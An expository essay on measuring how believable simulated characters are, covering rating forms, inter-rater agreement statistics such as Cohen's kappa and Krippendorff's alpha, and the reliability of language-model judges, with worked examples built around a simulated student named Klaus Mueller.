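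The researchers recommend yes-or-no marking, but their sample was small. Of 89 people who tried the game, 45 finished and 27 gave usable data, 16 with yes-or-no marks and 11 with the line. With 11 people, the true correlation for the line could plausibly be anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.5. Counting high and low stretches also suits yes-or-no marks better. Pacheco and colleagues suggest that analyzing when the line rises and falls might be fairer to that method.

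The 0.74 also depends on how the ratings were processed. When the researchers ignored stretches close to the average, it fell to 0.28 and then below zero. Participants had marked most moments as believable, so the average was already high and the filter removed nearly all the positive marks. Measuring from the middle of the scale instead fixed the problem. The final choice may also be an imperfect standard, since participants tended to pick the second opponent, perhaps because they remembered it better.

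For Klaus, marks over time would show the designers what to fix, which a final rating of 5 out of 7 would not. For example, an observer could mark the moment when a Smallville resident walked in on somebody in the dorm bathroom.

### One score or several

A questionnaire with several items can also help locate a fault. In their experiments with soldiers and civilians from a military shooter, Poivet and colleagues used a scale that covers eight qualities:

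- awareness of the surroundings
- behaviour that is easy to understand
- personality
- behaviour that draws attention
- predictability
- coherence
- change with experience
- social interaction with other characters

Adding these up assumes that more of each is always better, which isn't true. Suppose Klaus gives up his paper on gentrification after a long talk with Maria Lopez. His rating for change with experience would rise, his rating for predictability would probably fall, and the total might not change.

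A University of Oulu study, *An Empirical Evaluation of AI-Powered Non-Player Characters' Perceived Realism and Performance* (Korkiakoski, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2025), shows how far a total score can differ from the general impression. In April 2024, 18 people entered a virtual police station, where they had up to 20 minutes to question a suspect accused of stealing a case of beer, with help from a police partner. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model, played both characters. The participants then answered 36 questions about believability in nine categories, and the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 10.

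| Category | Average score |
|---|---|
| Social relationships | 8.24 |
| Behaviour | 8.09 |
| Intelligence | 7.99 |
| Visual properties | 6.48 |
| Awareness | 6.28 |
| Emotion | 6.16 |
| Personality | 5.74 |
| Agency | 5.34 |
| Overall believability | 7.69 |
| Published total | 6.67 |

The category for overall believability scored 7.69, about a point above the total of 6.67. (The total doesn't quite follow from the table. A plain average of the eight separate qualities is 6.79, or 6.89 with the overall category included. The gap is about a point on any of these figures.)

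One explanation is that people don't weigh the qualities equally. The characters did little but talk, and the three categories at the top of the table average 8.11, while the other five average 6.00. If participants had given the top three categories 80% of the weight, their overall judgement would have been

$$0.8 \times 8.11 + 0.2 \times 6.00 = 7.69,$$

which is exactly the score they gave. Other weights would fit as well, so this shows only that unequal weights could account for the gap. A plain average of the eight qualities gives the top three just 37.5%.

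The characters also lost points on some questions for behaving as their designers intended. The suspect was supposed to be nervous and socially awkward, and the partner taciturn. On the personality questions, participants said the characters weren't sympathetic, warm, extroverted or enthusiastic. Korkiakoski and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, but it lowered the total score. The same thing happened with agency, because both characters stood still throughout and took no action of their own. Participants could overlook this when judging the characters as a whole, but not when answering a question about it.

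Other questions were unclear. One asked whether the character was aware of other virtual characters. The partner could hear the interrogation but the suspect couldn't hear the partner, so the answer depended on which one the participant had in mind.

With so few participants, a one-point difference between groups can be due to chance. The group with a guilty suspect rated the visual properties 6.98 and the group with an innocent one rated them 5.99, although the graphics were identical. The gap between the overall score and the total is more credible because the same people gave both scores and the gap appeared in both groups, at 1.3 points in one and 0.7 in the other.

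A study should therefore collect an overall judgement and report it separately from the ratings of specific qualities. It can also collect separate ratings of verbal and non-verbal behaviour. In *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026), participants rate a virtual character's overall, verbal and non-verbal behaviour separately, from "Computer Program" to "Real Human". This lets a participant record that the speech seemed human but the gestures seemed mechanical. Participants using those end labels are again judging who is in control, so the labels would need replacing for Klaus.

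### What to compare the character with

A score of 5 out of 7 means little unless judges have scored something else on the same form. Smallville's human baseline was weak because its crowdworkers were amateurs playing characters they didn't know. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (Lu, Jeuring and Gatt, 2025) used a much stronger baseline, a professional script from a company that makes communication training.

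The script was a negotiation exercise in which a trainee talks to a simulated character. Lu and colleagues used the best route through the conversation, which had 23 usable exchanges. For each exchange, a small Llama 3 model, fine-tuned on 90 of the company's best scenarios, wrote an alternative to the character's scripted reply. The 38 participants each worked through about half of the conversation. At every exchange they saw the scripted reply and the model's in random order and chose the one that fitted better. After the last exchange they saw the pairs again and rated each reply on six qualities, including naturalness, interest and overall quality.

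Most participants preferred the human-written reply in 20 of the 23 exchanges. The share who chose the model's reply varied widely, from 5% (one of 19 people) in one exchange to 68% in another.

The ratings looked more favourable to the model. Lu and colleagues report no significant difference between the model and the script on five of the six qualities, and the model did better on the sixth, use of background knowledge. But as the conversation went on, the gap in overall quality, rated from 1 to 5, moved in the script's favour by 0.029 points per exchange, or about 0.6 points from the first exchange to the last.

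Part of the disagreement may come from the statistics. When a model of the ratings lets the gap between sources change with each exchange, its estimate of that gap normally describes the very start of the conversation, not the average, unless the analyst has re-centred the exchange numbers. If Lu and colleagues did not re-centre them, their result means that the sources started level and the gap then grew, which would fit the choices much better. The preference for the script didn't grow significantly over the conversation, though, so the two measures still don't match completely.

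Asking for both choices and ratings was useful because the choices showed which source people preferred and the ratings gave some idea why. Overall quality correlated most strongly with how interesting a reply was (0.66), then with how well it continued the conversation (0.57) and how natural it sounded (0.50). Ratings of how understandable a reply was were little help in comparing the sources because nearly every reply got full marks.

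One limit of the design is that the conversation followed the same route whichever reply a participant preferred, so choosing a bad reply had no effect on later exchanges. The model was also small and dates from 2024. A current model might not decline in the same way over 23 exchanges, and might well beat the script.

Lu and colleagues also showed five exchanges to two of the company's instructional designers. The designers wanted short replies that nudged the trainee towards the lesson, and they objected to a defensive or uncooperative tone even when it was plausible in the context. These standards suit a training exercise, but they don't test whether a character is believable. An expert who applies them might give a realistic furious customer a low rating. Before recruiting experts, a researcher has to decide whether they should judge how closely a character resembles real customers or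 how well it suits the training.

### A form for Klaus Mueller

The form below compares three versions of Klaus: the full program (A), the program without access to its memories (B), and a person who has studied his log and answers for him (C). This person should be an experienced role-player with plenty of time. Version B serves the same purpose as ELIZA, and a judge who can't tell it from the others probably isn't reading closely.

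One interviewer puts the same ten questions to all three. The judges are undergraduates, who know how students talk, and none of them took part in the interviews, so they have no stake in the questions. They read Klaus's opening description and then the three transcripts in random order, without knowing the source of each. The instructions define "believable" as plausible for the student in the description, regardless of spelling or answer length. Here is the form, filled in with an invented judge's answers.

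| Item | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. How believable is this as an interview with Klaus? (1 = not at all, 7 = completely) | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| 2. He sounds like the student in the description. (1–7) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| 3. He talks about particular people and events in his life. (1–7) | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 4. His answers agree with one another. (1–7) | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 5. His reactions suit the situations he is asked about. (1–7) | 6 | 6 | 5 |
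| 6. Put the three in order, most believable first. | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| 7. Which answer most affected your order? | Gets up at 6 in one answer and 7 in another | Doesn't know his own friends | Complains about the library chairs |

Judges answer the overall question first so that the specific ones don't influence their answer. They may leave an item blank if the transcript gives no evidence for it, which avoids low scores like those the stationary police characters got for agency.

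This judge gave A and C the same overall rating, so only the ranking shows that they preferred C. Item 4 and the comment suggest that C came first because A contradicted itself about when it gets up. Version B shows why an average of the specific ratings shouldn't replace item 1. Its four specific ratings average 4.25, well above its overall rating of 3, because a character who says almost nothing about his life has little to contradict.

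After handing in the form, the judge watches a ten-minute replay of Klaus's day in the simulated town and presses a key whenever he does something this student wouldn't do in that situation. The replay comes last to keep his behaviour from affecting the judge's view of his answers. The program saves the time of each key press so the designers can look up what was in Klaus's memory log at that moment. If the judge pressed the key when Klaus walked in on somebody in the bathroom, the designers would check whether the log recorded that the room was occupied. If it did, the fault lies in how the program used the information. Otherwise, Klaus had no way of knowing.

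## How well do human raters agree?

An invented judge filled in the form for Klaus Mueller. A second judge reading the same three transcripts might overlook the two different waking times in version A and find version C's complaint about the library chairs contrived. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different judges give the same item the same score, beyond what chance would produce. Published figures for simulated characters range from below zero to 0.87, on scales where 1 is perfect agreement. Differences between judges explain only part of that range. The rest comes from the choice of statistic, the questions, and how much the characters differ from one another.

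### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two judges read the same 50 answers by Klaus and mark each one believable or not. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Judge B: believable | Judge B: not believable |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A: believable | 35 | 5 |
| Judge A: not believable | 5 | 5 |

They gave the same mark to 40 of the 50 answers, or 80%. But each judge called 80% of the answers believable. Two people marking at random at that rate would both choose "believable" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both choose "not believable" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so they would agree on 68% of the answers without reading them. Cohen's kappa takes the agreement above that level as a share of the most there could have been:

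$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If each judge had rejected half of the answers, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.60.

Real studies show the same effect. In *Words Like Knives* (2025), which simulated quarrels between people with a shared history, raters agreed 80% of the time on how problematic a remark was, but the chance-corrected figure was 0.44. In *Drift-Bench* (2026), two annotators sorted 198 agent responses into five persona types, such as "avoidant" and "rational", and agreed 81% of the time, with a kappa of 0.76. Annotators guessing among five equally common labels would agree about 20% of the time, so correcting for chance lowered the figure only slightly.

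Agreement statistics also differ in how they estimate chance agreement. *Words Like Knives* reports a kappa of 0.68 for the believability of its conversations, but it used free-marginal kappa, which assumes that raters choosing by chance would pick each option equally often, regardless of how often they actually picked each one. On Klaus's table, free-marginal kappa is 0.60, while Cohen's kappa is 0.375.

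Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two judges. Krippendorff's alpha also copes with missing scores and can take account of distance, so that a 6 against a 7 counts as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 7:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

For numerical scores, D_o is the average squared difference between scores that different judges gave the same item. D_e is the average squared difference between all pairs of scores in the set. Alpha is 1 when judges always agree, about 0 when they agree only as much as they would if the scores were assigned at random, and negative when they agree less than that.

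There is no standard threshold for acceptable agreement between raters. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated patients with depression, follows a 1977 convention that calls agreement scores of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Beyond Description* (2025), a benchmark of how well models understand human actions, treats a Krippendorff's alpha above 0.67 as high. Krippendorff recommended at least 0.8 and accepted 0.67 only for tentative conclusions.

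### The same order and a low alpha

Two judges can rank characters identically and still have a low alpha. In this invented example, they score four Smallville residents on a scale of 1 to 7.

| | Klaus | Maria | Isabella | Sam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Judge B | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The judges are two points apart on every character, so D_o is 4. The average squared difference between any two of the eight scores is 5.14, which gives an alpha of 1 − 4/5.14, or 0.22. If Judge A had been one point more generous, alpha would have been −0.13. Yet both judges put Sam first and Klaus last, and subtracting each judge's own average from their scores would bring alpha to 1. The two-point gap matters for reporting that Klaus scores 2 out of 7, but not for finding which character is most believable.

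In the human evaluation of *AURA*, the five-resident town, Li and colleagues showed eight people pairs of answers to 50 questions, one from the full system and one from a plain language model, without labels and in random order. The raters scored both answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, awareness of the environment, believability and factual accuracy. The full system averaged 3.75 for believability and the plain model 2.16. Seven of the eight raters gave the full system higher scores on average. At least six raters preferred it in 148 of the 200 combinations of question and quality, and no combination had six or more preferring the plain model.

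Despite this, alpha ranged from 0.34 to 0.47 across qualities on the raw scores, and from 0.03 to 0.17 on the gaps between the two systems' scores. Li and colleagues attribute the very low figures to differences in how raters used the scale, since some marked a clear preference with a 5 and a 1 and others with a 4 and a 2.

A second reason is that alpha depends on how much the items differ from one another, and when one system wins almost everywhere, the gaps may not vary much from question to question. If two raters preferred the full system on all four questions, one always by four points and the other always by two, their alpha would be −0.75. The low figures in *AURA* therefore mean that the raters didn't agree on which questions the full system won by most, but they don't weaken the finding that it won.

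Raters agree more readily when the difference between systems is obvious. The plain model was easy to beat because it knew almost nothing about the town. When another eight volunteers later compared the full system with a close competitor, the two believability scores were 3.65 and 3.63, and the average correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.24.

### How far the figures spread

Other teams have reported much higher agreement. In *Sentipolis*, linguists from three institutions used a written rubric to score conversations between emotional agents. In *HAMLET* (2025), annotators rated dramas performed live by language-model actors. Agreement was at the lower end in *Evaluating Role-Consistency in LLMs for Counselor Training* (Rudolph, Engert and Albrecht, 2026), where three raters judged a simulated client that German-speaking students use to practise online counselling.

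| Study | What the raters judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Sentipolis* | Whether emotions carry over from one conversation to the next | α = 0.87 |
| *Sentipolis* | Believability | α = 0.81 |
| *Sentipolis* | Empathy | α = 0.58 |
| *HAMLET* | Performance of the character | α = 0.75 |
| *PSI-Bench* | Simulated patients, judged by mental health professionals | Fleiss' κ = 0.43 to 0.57 |
| *AURA* | Four qualities, raw scores | α = 0.34 to 0.47 |
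| Rudolph and colleagues | Fit with the conversation so far | α = 0.46 |
| Rudolph and colleagues | Fit with the client's description | α = 0.28 |

The last figure looks dismal, but the raters agreed more often than it suggests. They called 88%, 90% and 80% of the client's answers fully in character. People marking at random at those rates would agree about 75% of the time, so an alpha of 0.28 corresponds to roughly 82% raw agreement. (This treats the three possible labels as plain categories and counts only the three people. Rudolph and colleagues also had GPT-4 score the answers, and it is unclear whether its scores entered the alpha. GPT-4 put 24% of the answers in the worst category, against 1% to 9% for the people, so including it would have lowered the figure.)

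The raters disagreed over the few answers that weren't fully in character. The middle label was for answers that fit the character but that the person would probably have put differently, which is hard to judge. About a third of the test cases were also deliberately strange. The counsellor might be rude, or ask a worried mother to name the longest river in the world, and the client descriptions don't cover how she should reply.

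Measured agreement between human raters can even be negative, as it was for one measure in *RPGBENCH*, a benchmark of text adventures. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2025) had 15 people rate play from 20 games in which a language model ran the story and played the main character opposite the player. They split the ratings at random into two halves and correlated eight models' average scores in one half with their scores in the other. The correlation was 0.71 for consistency with the facts about the character, 0.51 for how interesting the story was, 0.47 for the choices offered to the player and −0.31 for personality, which the raters judged with a ten-item questionnaire.

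On a scale from 0 to 1, the eight models' average personality scores ranged only from 0.63 to 0.67, while the two halves of the raters differed by 0.023 on a typical model. With the models so close together, their order is mostly noise, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that the two halves held opposite views. When other raters saw the character's personality description and scored the match directly, the models' averages ranged from 0.72 to 0.83 and the correlation rose to 0.65. Even that correlation is uncertain, because it rests on eight pairs of numbers.

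The questionnaire score may also have been flawed. The printed formula for neuroticism is backwards, adding points when raters find the character calm and subtracting them when they find it anxious. If the scores were calculated this way, a model that played a calm hero well would have lost marks for it.

### Vague questions and uneven scales

Raters given only the word "believable" must decide for themselves whether it covers spelling, politeness or consistency with a backstory. Studies usually address this with a written definition and worked examples. *Sotopia-RL* (2025), a study of training agents for social situations, has annotators lower the believability score of an agent that repeats itself, but not give a 1 for a single repetition. The believability rubric in *Sentipolis* also lists specific faults, such as confusing one's own identity with another's.

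The evidence that rubrics improve agreement is encouraging but indirect. *HAMLET* credits its guidelines for an overall alpha of 0.73, and *Sentipolis* has the highest figures in the table, but neither study had a comparison group of raters working without a rubric. The *Sentipolis* rubric also helped less with empathy. A conversation with no emotion to respond to gets a neutral 5, and careful raters can disagree about whether a conversation contained any. A detailed rubric can also narrow what raters judge. Raters who have learned to count repetitions will agree about repetitions, which may be only a small part of what makes Klaus convincing.

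Vague criteria also encourage a halo effect, which *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) defines as correlation among a rater's separate scores beyond what the real qualities explain. Human raters gave the invented personas, such as Zephyr Orion, nearly identical scores on five dimensions, which looks like a halo effect.

When raters use a scale differently, the simplest remedy is to have them compare items directly. *Beyond Belief* (2026) illustrates the problem, although its raters judged the trustworthiness of texts, not characters. One rater averaged 3.53 and the other 2.75 over the same 180 texts, and their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.39. When they compared 200 pairs, they agreed 87% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79. The pairs were a separate task, so the format may not explain the whole difference in agreement.

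Rudolph and colleagues saw a similar rise in agreement when three raters sorted the answers of eight model versions side by side. Alpha was 0.60, and they attribute the rise to raters being able to compare answers. But one of the eight was a small model that was clearly worse than the rest, and a wider range of quality raises alpha by itself.

Where ratings already exist, a statistical model can separate the strictness of the judge from the quality of the character. The many-facet Rasch model, which *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies to ratings of hateful comments, can be written in a simple form as

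$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta - s - \tau_k$$

P_k is the probability that a judge gives the score k, θ is the quality of the item, s is the judge's severity, and τ_k is the difficulty of the step from k − 1 to k. Suppose a lenient judge is equally likely to give Klaus a 4 or a 5. A judge one unit more severe, choosing between the same two scores, would give the 5 about 27% of the time. With enough overlapping ratings, the model can estimate both judges' severity and place Klaus on a common scale.

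*VetScore* (2026) used a version of this model on ratings of how much harm wrong veterinary claims could do. The annotators differed systematically, and a model can correct that kind of difference. The model can't help when judges disagree about how to rank the items, and it needs judges who have rated some of the same items.

### Raters who don't know the character

In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), peer supporters and experts rated the same simulated client over 12 sessions. Kappa was −0.24 for their ratings of whether the client was natural. The peer supporters' scores were consistently more favourable, and some were four points higher on a scale of 1 to 7. Twelve sessions are too few to estimate kappa precisely, but the one-sided gap suggests that the two groups had different clients in mind when they judged realism.

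Recruiting raters who know the kind of person being simulated makes their ratings more meaningful but does less to improve agreement. The professionals in *PSI-Bench* reached only moderate kappas, but they commented that some simulated patients were too polished and too quick to propose solutions, whereas real patients may at first feel overwhelmed. A lay rater could easily have mistaken that polish for quality.

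No one is an expert on an invented resident such as Klaus, but researchers can give raters the facts. The first *AURA* evaluation showed raters the answers but not the state of the town. The rater who preferred the plain model later explained that they had counted plausible details they couldn't verify as errors. This was a harsh standard, but a later check did find invented places in 2 of the 50 answers, including a "Cozy Corner Cafe" in a town whose only café has another name.

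The second panel did see the town's actual state. Its eight raters scored the full system 0.29 points lower than its competitor on factual accuracy, and none scored it higher. So raters with the facts could detect a difference in accuracy. However, the panels compared different systems. A clean test of whether the facts matter would give the same answers to one group with the facts and another without.

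### Smooth prose, long transcripts and expectations

Raters can agree more because they make the same error. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had models write answers with varying assertiveness and found that a confident tone skewed how many factual errors people noticed. If Isabella confidently misstates Sam's plans, ten raters may all believe her and so agree closely in their ratings.

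Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, call this the fluency fallacy and propose a way to measure it. Researchers would collect decisions whose validity they can check and ask raters how plausible each one is. The measure is the chance that a randomly chosen invalid decision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen valid one. At 0.5, plausibility doesn't help tell valid decisions from invalid ones, and above 0.5 it misleads. For Klaus, the set could be twenty answers, ten of which include a detail his log doesn't support.

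Taillandier and colleagues also suggest removing the prose and showing evaluators only what the agents did, such as where they went or how they voted. This would work for checking whether Klaus kept to his plans, but not for judging how he talks. Taillandier and colleagues did not test these safeguards.

Long transcripts tire raters. In *DynSess* (2026), three trained annotators rated role-playing models over conversations of 50 turns each, and 40 such conversations come to 2,000 turns. In *RPGBENCH*, Yu and colleagues divided each game into its ten rounds, had the same person score every round separately with the history still on screen, and averaged the results. This probably helps raters stay attentive, though neither study compared tired raters with fresh ones. A researcher could test for fatigue by placing the same transcript near the start of one rater's session and near the end of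 another's. Scoring by rounds can also miss gradual change, since Klaus could be convincing in every round while changing a little in each.

Raters may also score an answer lower because they believe a machine wrote it. Hiding the source is the remedy. *CRPO* (2026), which presents a method for training role-playing agents, hid the models' identities from four graduate students and shuffled the order, and reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64 on part of the results. Li and colleagues also deleted a "heads-up" label that would have identified their system. Its answers were still nearly twice as long as the competitor's, so an attentive rater could have learned to recognise them. None of these studies had a group that knew the sources, so the size of the effect is unknown. A study could measure it by telling half the judges that the human role-player's answers came from an AI.

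### Taste, and what more raters can do

Some disagreement would remain after all of these remedies. In *RPGBENCH*, annotators who disliked combat would probably find any story full of fights less interesting, and that isn't an error to correct. Some disagreement about believability also comes from personal taste and experience. One reader may find Klaus's devotion to studying gentrification touching, while another may find it implausible because they have never met a student like that.

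Differences in taste and careless scoring both lower alpha, but a researcher can tell them apart by having each judge score some transcripts twice, a few weeks apart. A judge who gives the same scores both times but differs from everyone else has a stable opinion. If the scores change, the judge is guessing or the question is too vague to answer. If the stable opinions fall into groups, as those of the peer supporters and the experts may have done, each group needs its own average.

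Adding raters steadies an average even when individuals agree poorly. If r is the reliability of one rater's scores, the reliability of the average of m raters is

$$R_m = \frac{m\,r}{1 + (m-1)\,r}$$

If the pooled alpha of 0.43 for *AURA*'s raw scores is taken as the reliability of a single rater, the average of eight raters has a reliability of 0.86, so a second panel of eight similar raters would give the answers much the same average scores. Combining raters also helped in Smallville. The published test statistic implies that two evaluators' rankings correlated at only about 0.29 on average, but the 100 evaluators together still ranked most of the five sources in a clear order.

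A steady average can still be hard to interpret. If 50 judges find Klaus's good manners plausible for a student and give him a 6, and 50 find them wooden and give him a 2, the average is 4, a score nobody gave. Another hundred judges would average 4 again. Adding judges can't resolve the disagreement because the instructions left open whether manners count.

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 870 sets of ratings of a simulated user, three for each of 290 dialogues, from a standard four-question survey of human-likeness. The average was 4.46 out of 5, with a spread of 0.87 between individual ratings. If the ratings were independent, this estimates the crowdworkers' average to within about 0.06 points. But they may have meant different things by "humanlike", and any bias they shared, such as a liking for fluent prose, would also affect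 the average.

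## Can a language model replace the human rater?

Human ratings are slow and expensive, so evaluators of role-play increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that scores outputs in place of a person. How well this works depends on what the judge has to score. In 2023, GPT-4's believability scores correlated with people's at only 0.45. In a 2026 study, GPT-5.1 agreed with each of two annotators almost as well as the annotators agreed with each other. But GPT-5.1 could compare each reply with a reference answer, and there is no reference answer for how believable a simulated character like Klaus Mueller is.

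### What a judge saves and what it reads

*SOTOPIA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) used a language model as a judge because it produced too many conversations for people to rate. In each conversation, two characters pursued private goals. One might want to sell a car for at least $3,400 while the other wants it for less. Four models played the characters in 450 such tasks, in every pairing. If that means ten pairings, counting each model paired with itself, there were 4,500 conversations. Each conversation rated by people had two crowdworkers, who each took 10 to 15 minutes, so rating everything this way would have taken 1,500 to 2,250 hours. Only 43 of 235 workers had passed the vetting. People therefore rated about 200 conversations, while GPT-4 rated the full set.

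GPT-4 got the same instructions as the crowdworkers. For believability, it had to look for much the same faults that Sentipolis later listed for its linguists, such as repeating the other speaker's words for no reason. It had to write out its reasoning and then give a whole-number score from 0 to 10.

Most judge prompts share these parts. Those of Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, which tests whether characters fade over more than 100 rounds of dialogue, contain a task, a question, a reply, a rubric and a fixed output format. On that pattern, a prompt for Klaus might read:

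> Score the response using only the rubric. Write your reasoning first, then a whole number from 1 to 5.
>
> Character: Klaus Mueller, 20, a sociology student writing a paper on gentrification.
>
> Question: What would you do if your breakfast were burning?
>
> Response: I'd turn off the stove and open a window. Then I'd probably just eat at Hobbs Cafe.
>
> Rubric: 1 = this student would never say this; 3 = plausible, but some details don't fit him; 5 = everything fits him.

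The reasoning comes before the score because a language model writes its output in order, so a score written first could not depend on reasoning written after it. The evaluator can also check the reasoning when a score looks odd.

A more detailed rubric doesn't necessarily help. When Zhou and colleagues described what each band of scores meant, the judge's correlation with people fell from 0.45 to 0.35 on believability and from 0.33 to −0.59 on keeping to social rules.

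### GPT-4 as a judge in 2023

The crowdworkers in *SOTOPIA* were an unreliable standard for judging GPT-4. Their published kappa of 0.503 pools seven qualities, after merging each 11-point scale into five bands. For believability alone, the kappa is 0.20. Zhou and colleagues used free-marginal kappa, which sets chance agreement among five bands at 20%, so a kappa of 0.20 means that two workers put a character in the same band only 36% of the time. With three bands, the kappa for believability rises to 0.45. Qualities such as keeping secrets (0.95) raise the pooled figure considerably. Most characters presumably revealed no secrets, so both workers could easily mark a zero.

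GPT-4's believability scores correlated with the workers' average at 0.45 when a model played the character and 0.27 when a person did. Squared, these correlations mean that GPT-4's scores account for about 20% and 7% of the variation in the human scores. The correlations were higher for whether a character reached its goal, at 0.71 and 0.78. A judge can find the price a buyer paid in the transcript, but has no such fact to check when deciding whether the buyer sounded like a real one.

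Some of the shortfall on believability must come from disagreement among the human raters, because no judge can closely track the average of two raters who seldom agree. Zhou and colleagues don't report how well one worker's believability scores correlated with another's, so we can't tell how much of the gap was due to GPT-4.

The average scores are more revealing.

| Model playing the character | Believability, scored by GPT-4 | Believability, scored by people |
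|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.28 | 7.63 |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.15 | 6.80 |
| Llama 2 | 8.10 | 4.28 |

GPT-4 put the models in the same order as the crowdworkers did. But people saw a gap of 3.35 points between the best and the worst, and GPT-4 saw one of 1.18. Zhou and colleagues found that Llama 2 often lost its persona or failed to move the conversation forward, and people scored it accordingly. GPT-4 gave it 8.10. (The two columns cover different sets of conversations, because the human-rated set leaves out a fourth and weaker model. Since weak partners drag a conversation down, leaving it out should have raised the human scores, if anything.)

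GPT-4 also scored 60 conversations on the 20 hardest tasks, in which people talked either to GPT-4 or to each other. It gave its own characters 9.25 for believability and the people 9.10 and 9.15. This ceiling effect helps explain the correlation of 0.27, since scores that barely vary tend to correlate weakly with other scores. Human annotators also scored the two groups alike, at about 8.5.

Yet the two groups talked differently. GPT-4 used 45.5 words per turn and the people used 16.8, and GPT-4 habitually rephrased what its partner had just said before answering. The prompt lists repeating the other person's words without reason as a fault. Either both kinds of judge took the habit for polite listening or they didn't notice it.

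### Can the judge tell who is speaking?

In *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the judge has the simpler task of identifying a speaker. It reads two lines of dialogue, is told who said the first, and divides its confidence among four candidates for the second, each with a written profile. The dialogues come from 771 English novels, from Chinese screenplays, and from a video series in which experts explain a topic at five levels of difficulty. For the fictional dialogues, the researchers chose wrong candidates whose profiles resembled the correct speaker's.

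In one item, Harry Potter worries that Ron doesn't understand him and insists that Malfoy is plotting something. The second speaker tells Harry that he is getting obsessed. Readers can tell from Harry's thoughts that this speaker is Ron, but a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a probability of 75% and Ron 10%, with the explanation that the tone was too measured for Ron.

The best model, a slightly earlier version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified 68.8% of speakers, while twenty students identified 90.8%. The models and the students answered different questions, so the 22-point gap doesn't directly measure how far model judges lag behind people. The researchers gave the models questions that one model had answered with low confidence, and gave the students questions that another model had got wrong.

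They started with more than 110,000 items, removed very short replies, and ran the rest through Qwen-max, a model from January 2025. They then removed every item on which Qwen-max had more than 50% confidence in the right speaker. This left 28,565 items, on which Qwen-max scored 36.1%. If Qwen-max saw all 110,000 items, it was right about the 81,000 or so that the filter removed and about 10,000 of those that remained, so its accuracy before filtering would have been roughly 83%. The filter had a sensible purpose, since many items gave away the speaker's name. But the resulting scores measure performance on items that are hard for Qwen-max and models like it, so they are weak evidence of how often a judge would go wrong on ordinary dialogue.

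The students answered 50 items, all drawn from cases where another model, DeepSeek-R1, had been confident and wrong, so DeepSeek-R1 would score zero on them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues argue that this selection is conservative, because people would have done even better on a random sample. That may be true, but items that a model gets wrong aren't necessarily hard for people. The students got 93% on the items from novels and 60% on the three from Chinese screenplays, for which some of them may have needed a translation tool.

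The answer key has faults too. One printed example is a sarcastic speech from *A Storm of Swords* by somebody who has visited Castle Black. According to the accompanying analysis, only Tyrion Lannister could have said it, but the item marks Tywin as correct. Two printed examples list one character twice under different names, so a judge has to split its confidence between the two names.

The students' result still shows that a strong model can be confidently wrong about lines that most readers place correctly. How much this matters for judging Klaus is less clear. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues call speaker identification a precondition for judging role-play, but a judge normally gets a transcript that names the speakers. I think the better reason to care about the result is that the test requires a model to decide whether a line suits Ron more than Hermione. A judge that expects Ron to be hot-headed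 will mark down an agent that plays him accurately in a calm moment.

Accuracy on the test rose quickly as models improved, from 33.4% for GPT-3.5 to 58.2% for GPT-4.1 and 68.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models trained to reason at length did especially well. Models further trained on role-play did worse than the versions they came from. Showing the judge a few solved examples helped a little, while asking it several times and taking a vote made almost no difference, presumably because it repeated the same mistake. The tests stop at mid-2025, and stronger models have appeared since, so 68.8% may not reflect how well judges do now.

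### Four ways to count agreement

Language-model judges appear to do far better in later validations. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used Atla Selene Mini, a small open-weight model built for judging. One of the researchers rated 50 lines of dialogue by hand on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge gave the same score on 64% of the lines and a score within one point on 94%.

Whether that is good depends on how the human scores were spread, which the study doesn't report. Suppose people score ten of Klaus's answers 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5 and 2. They give the 2 because he claims to be a violinist. Here are three invented judges for the same ten answers.

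| Judge | Average score (people: 4.1) | Exact matches | Within one point | Correlation | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one point below people | 3.1 | 0% | 100% | 1.00 | −0.22 |
| Matches people, but gives the violinist a 4 | 4.3 | 90% | 90% | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gives every answer a 4 | 4.0 | 60% | 90% | undefined | 0 |

The judge that gives every answer a 4 without reading it still gets 60% and 90%, close to the published 64% and 94%, and its average is the nearest to people's. Its kappa of 0 shows the problem. But kappa underrates the strict judge, which puts all ten answers in exactly the right order and would be ideal for comparing two versions of Klaus. Correlation isn't affected by strictness, so it is high for that judge but doesn't show that its scores are a point too low.

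The judge that missed the violinist does well on nearly every measure, and a designer could use it to find out how good Klaus is on average. But only one answer needed fixing, and the judge missed it, so it failed as a way to find such answers.

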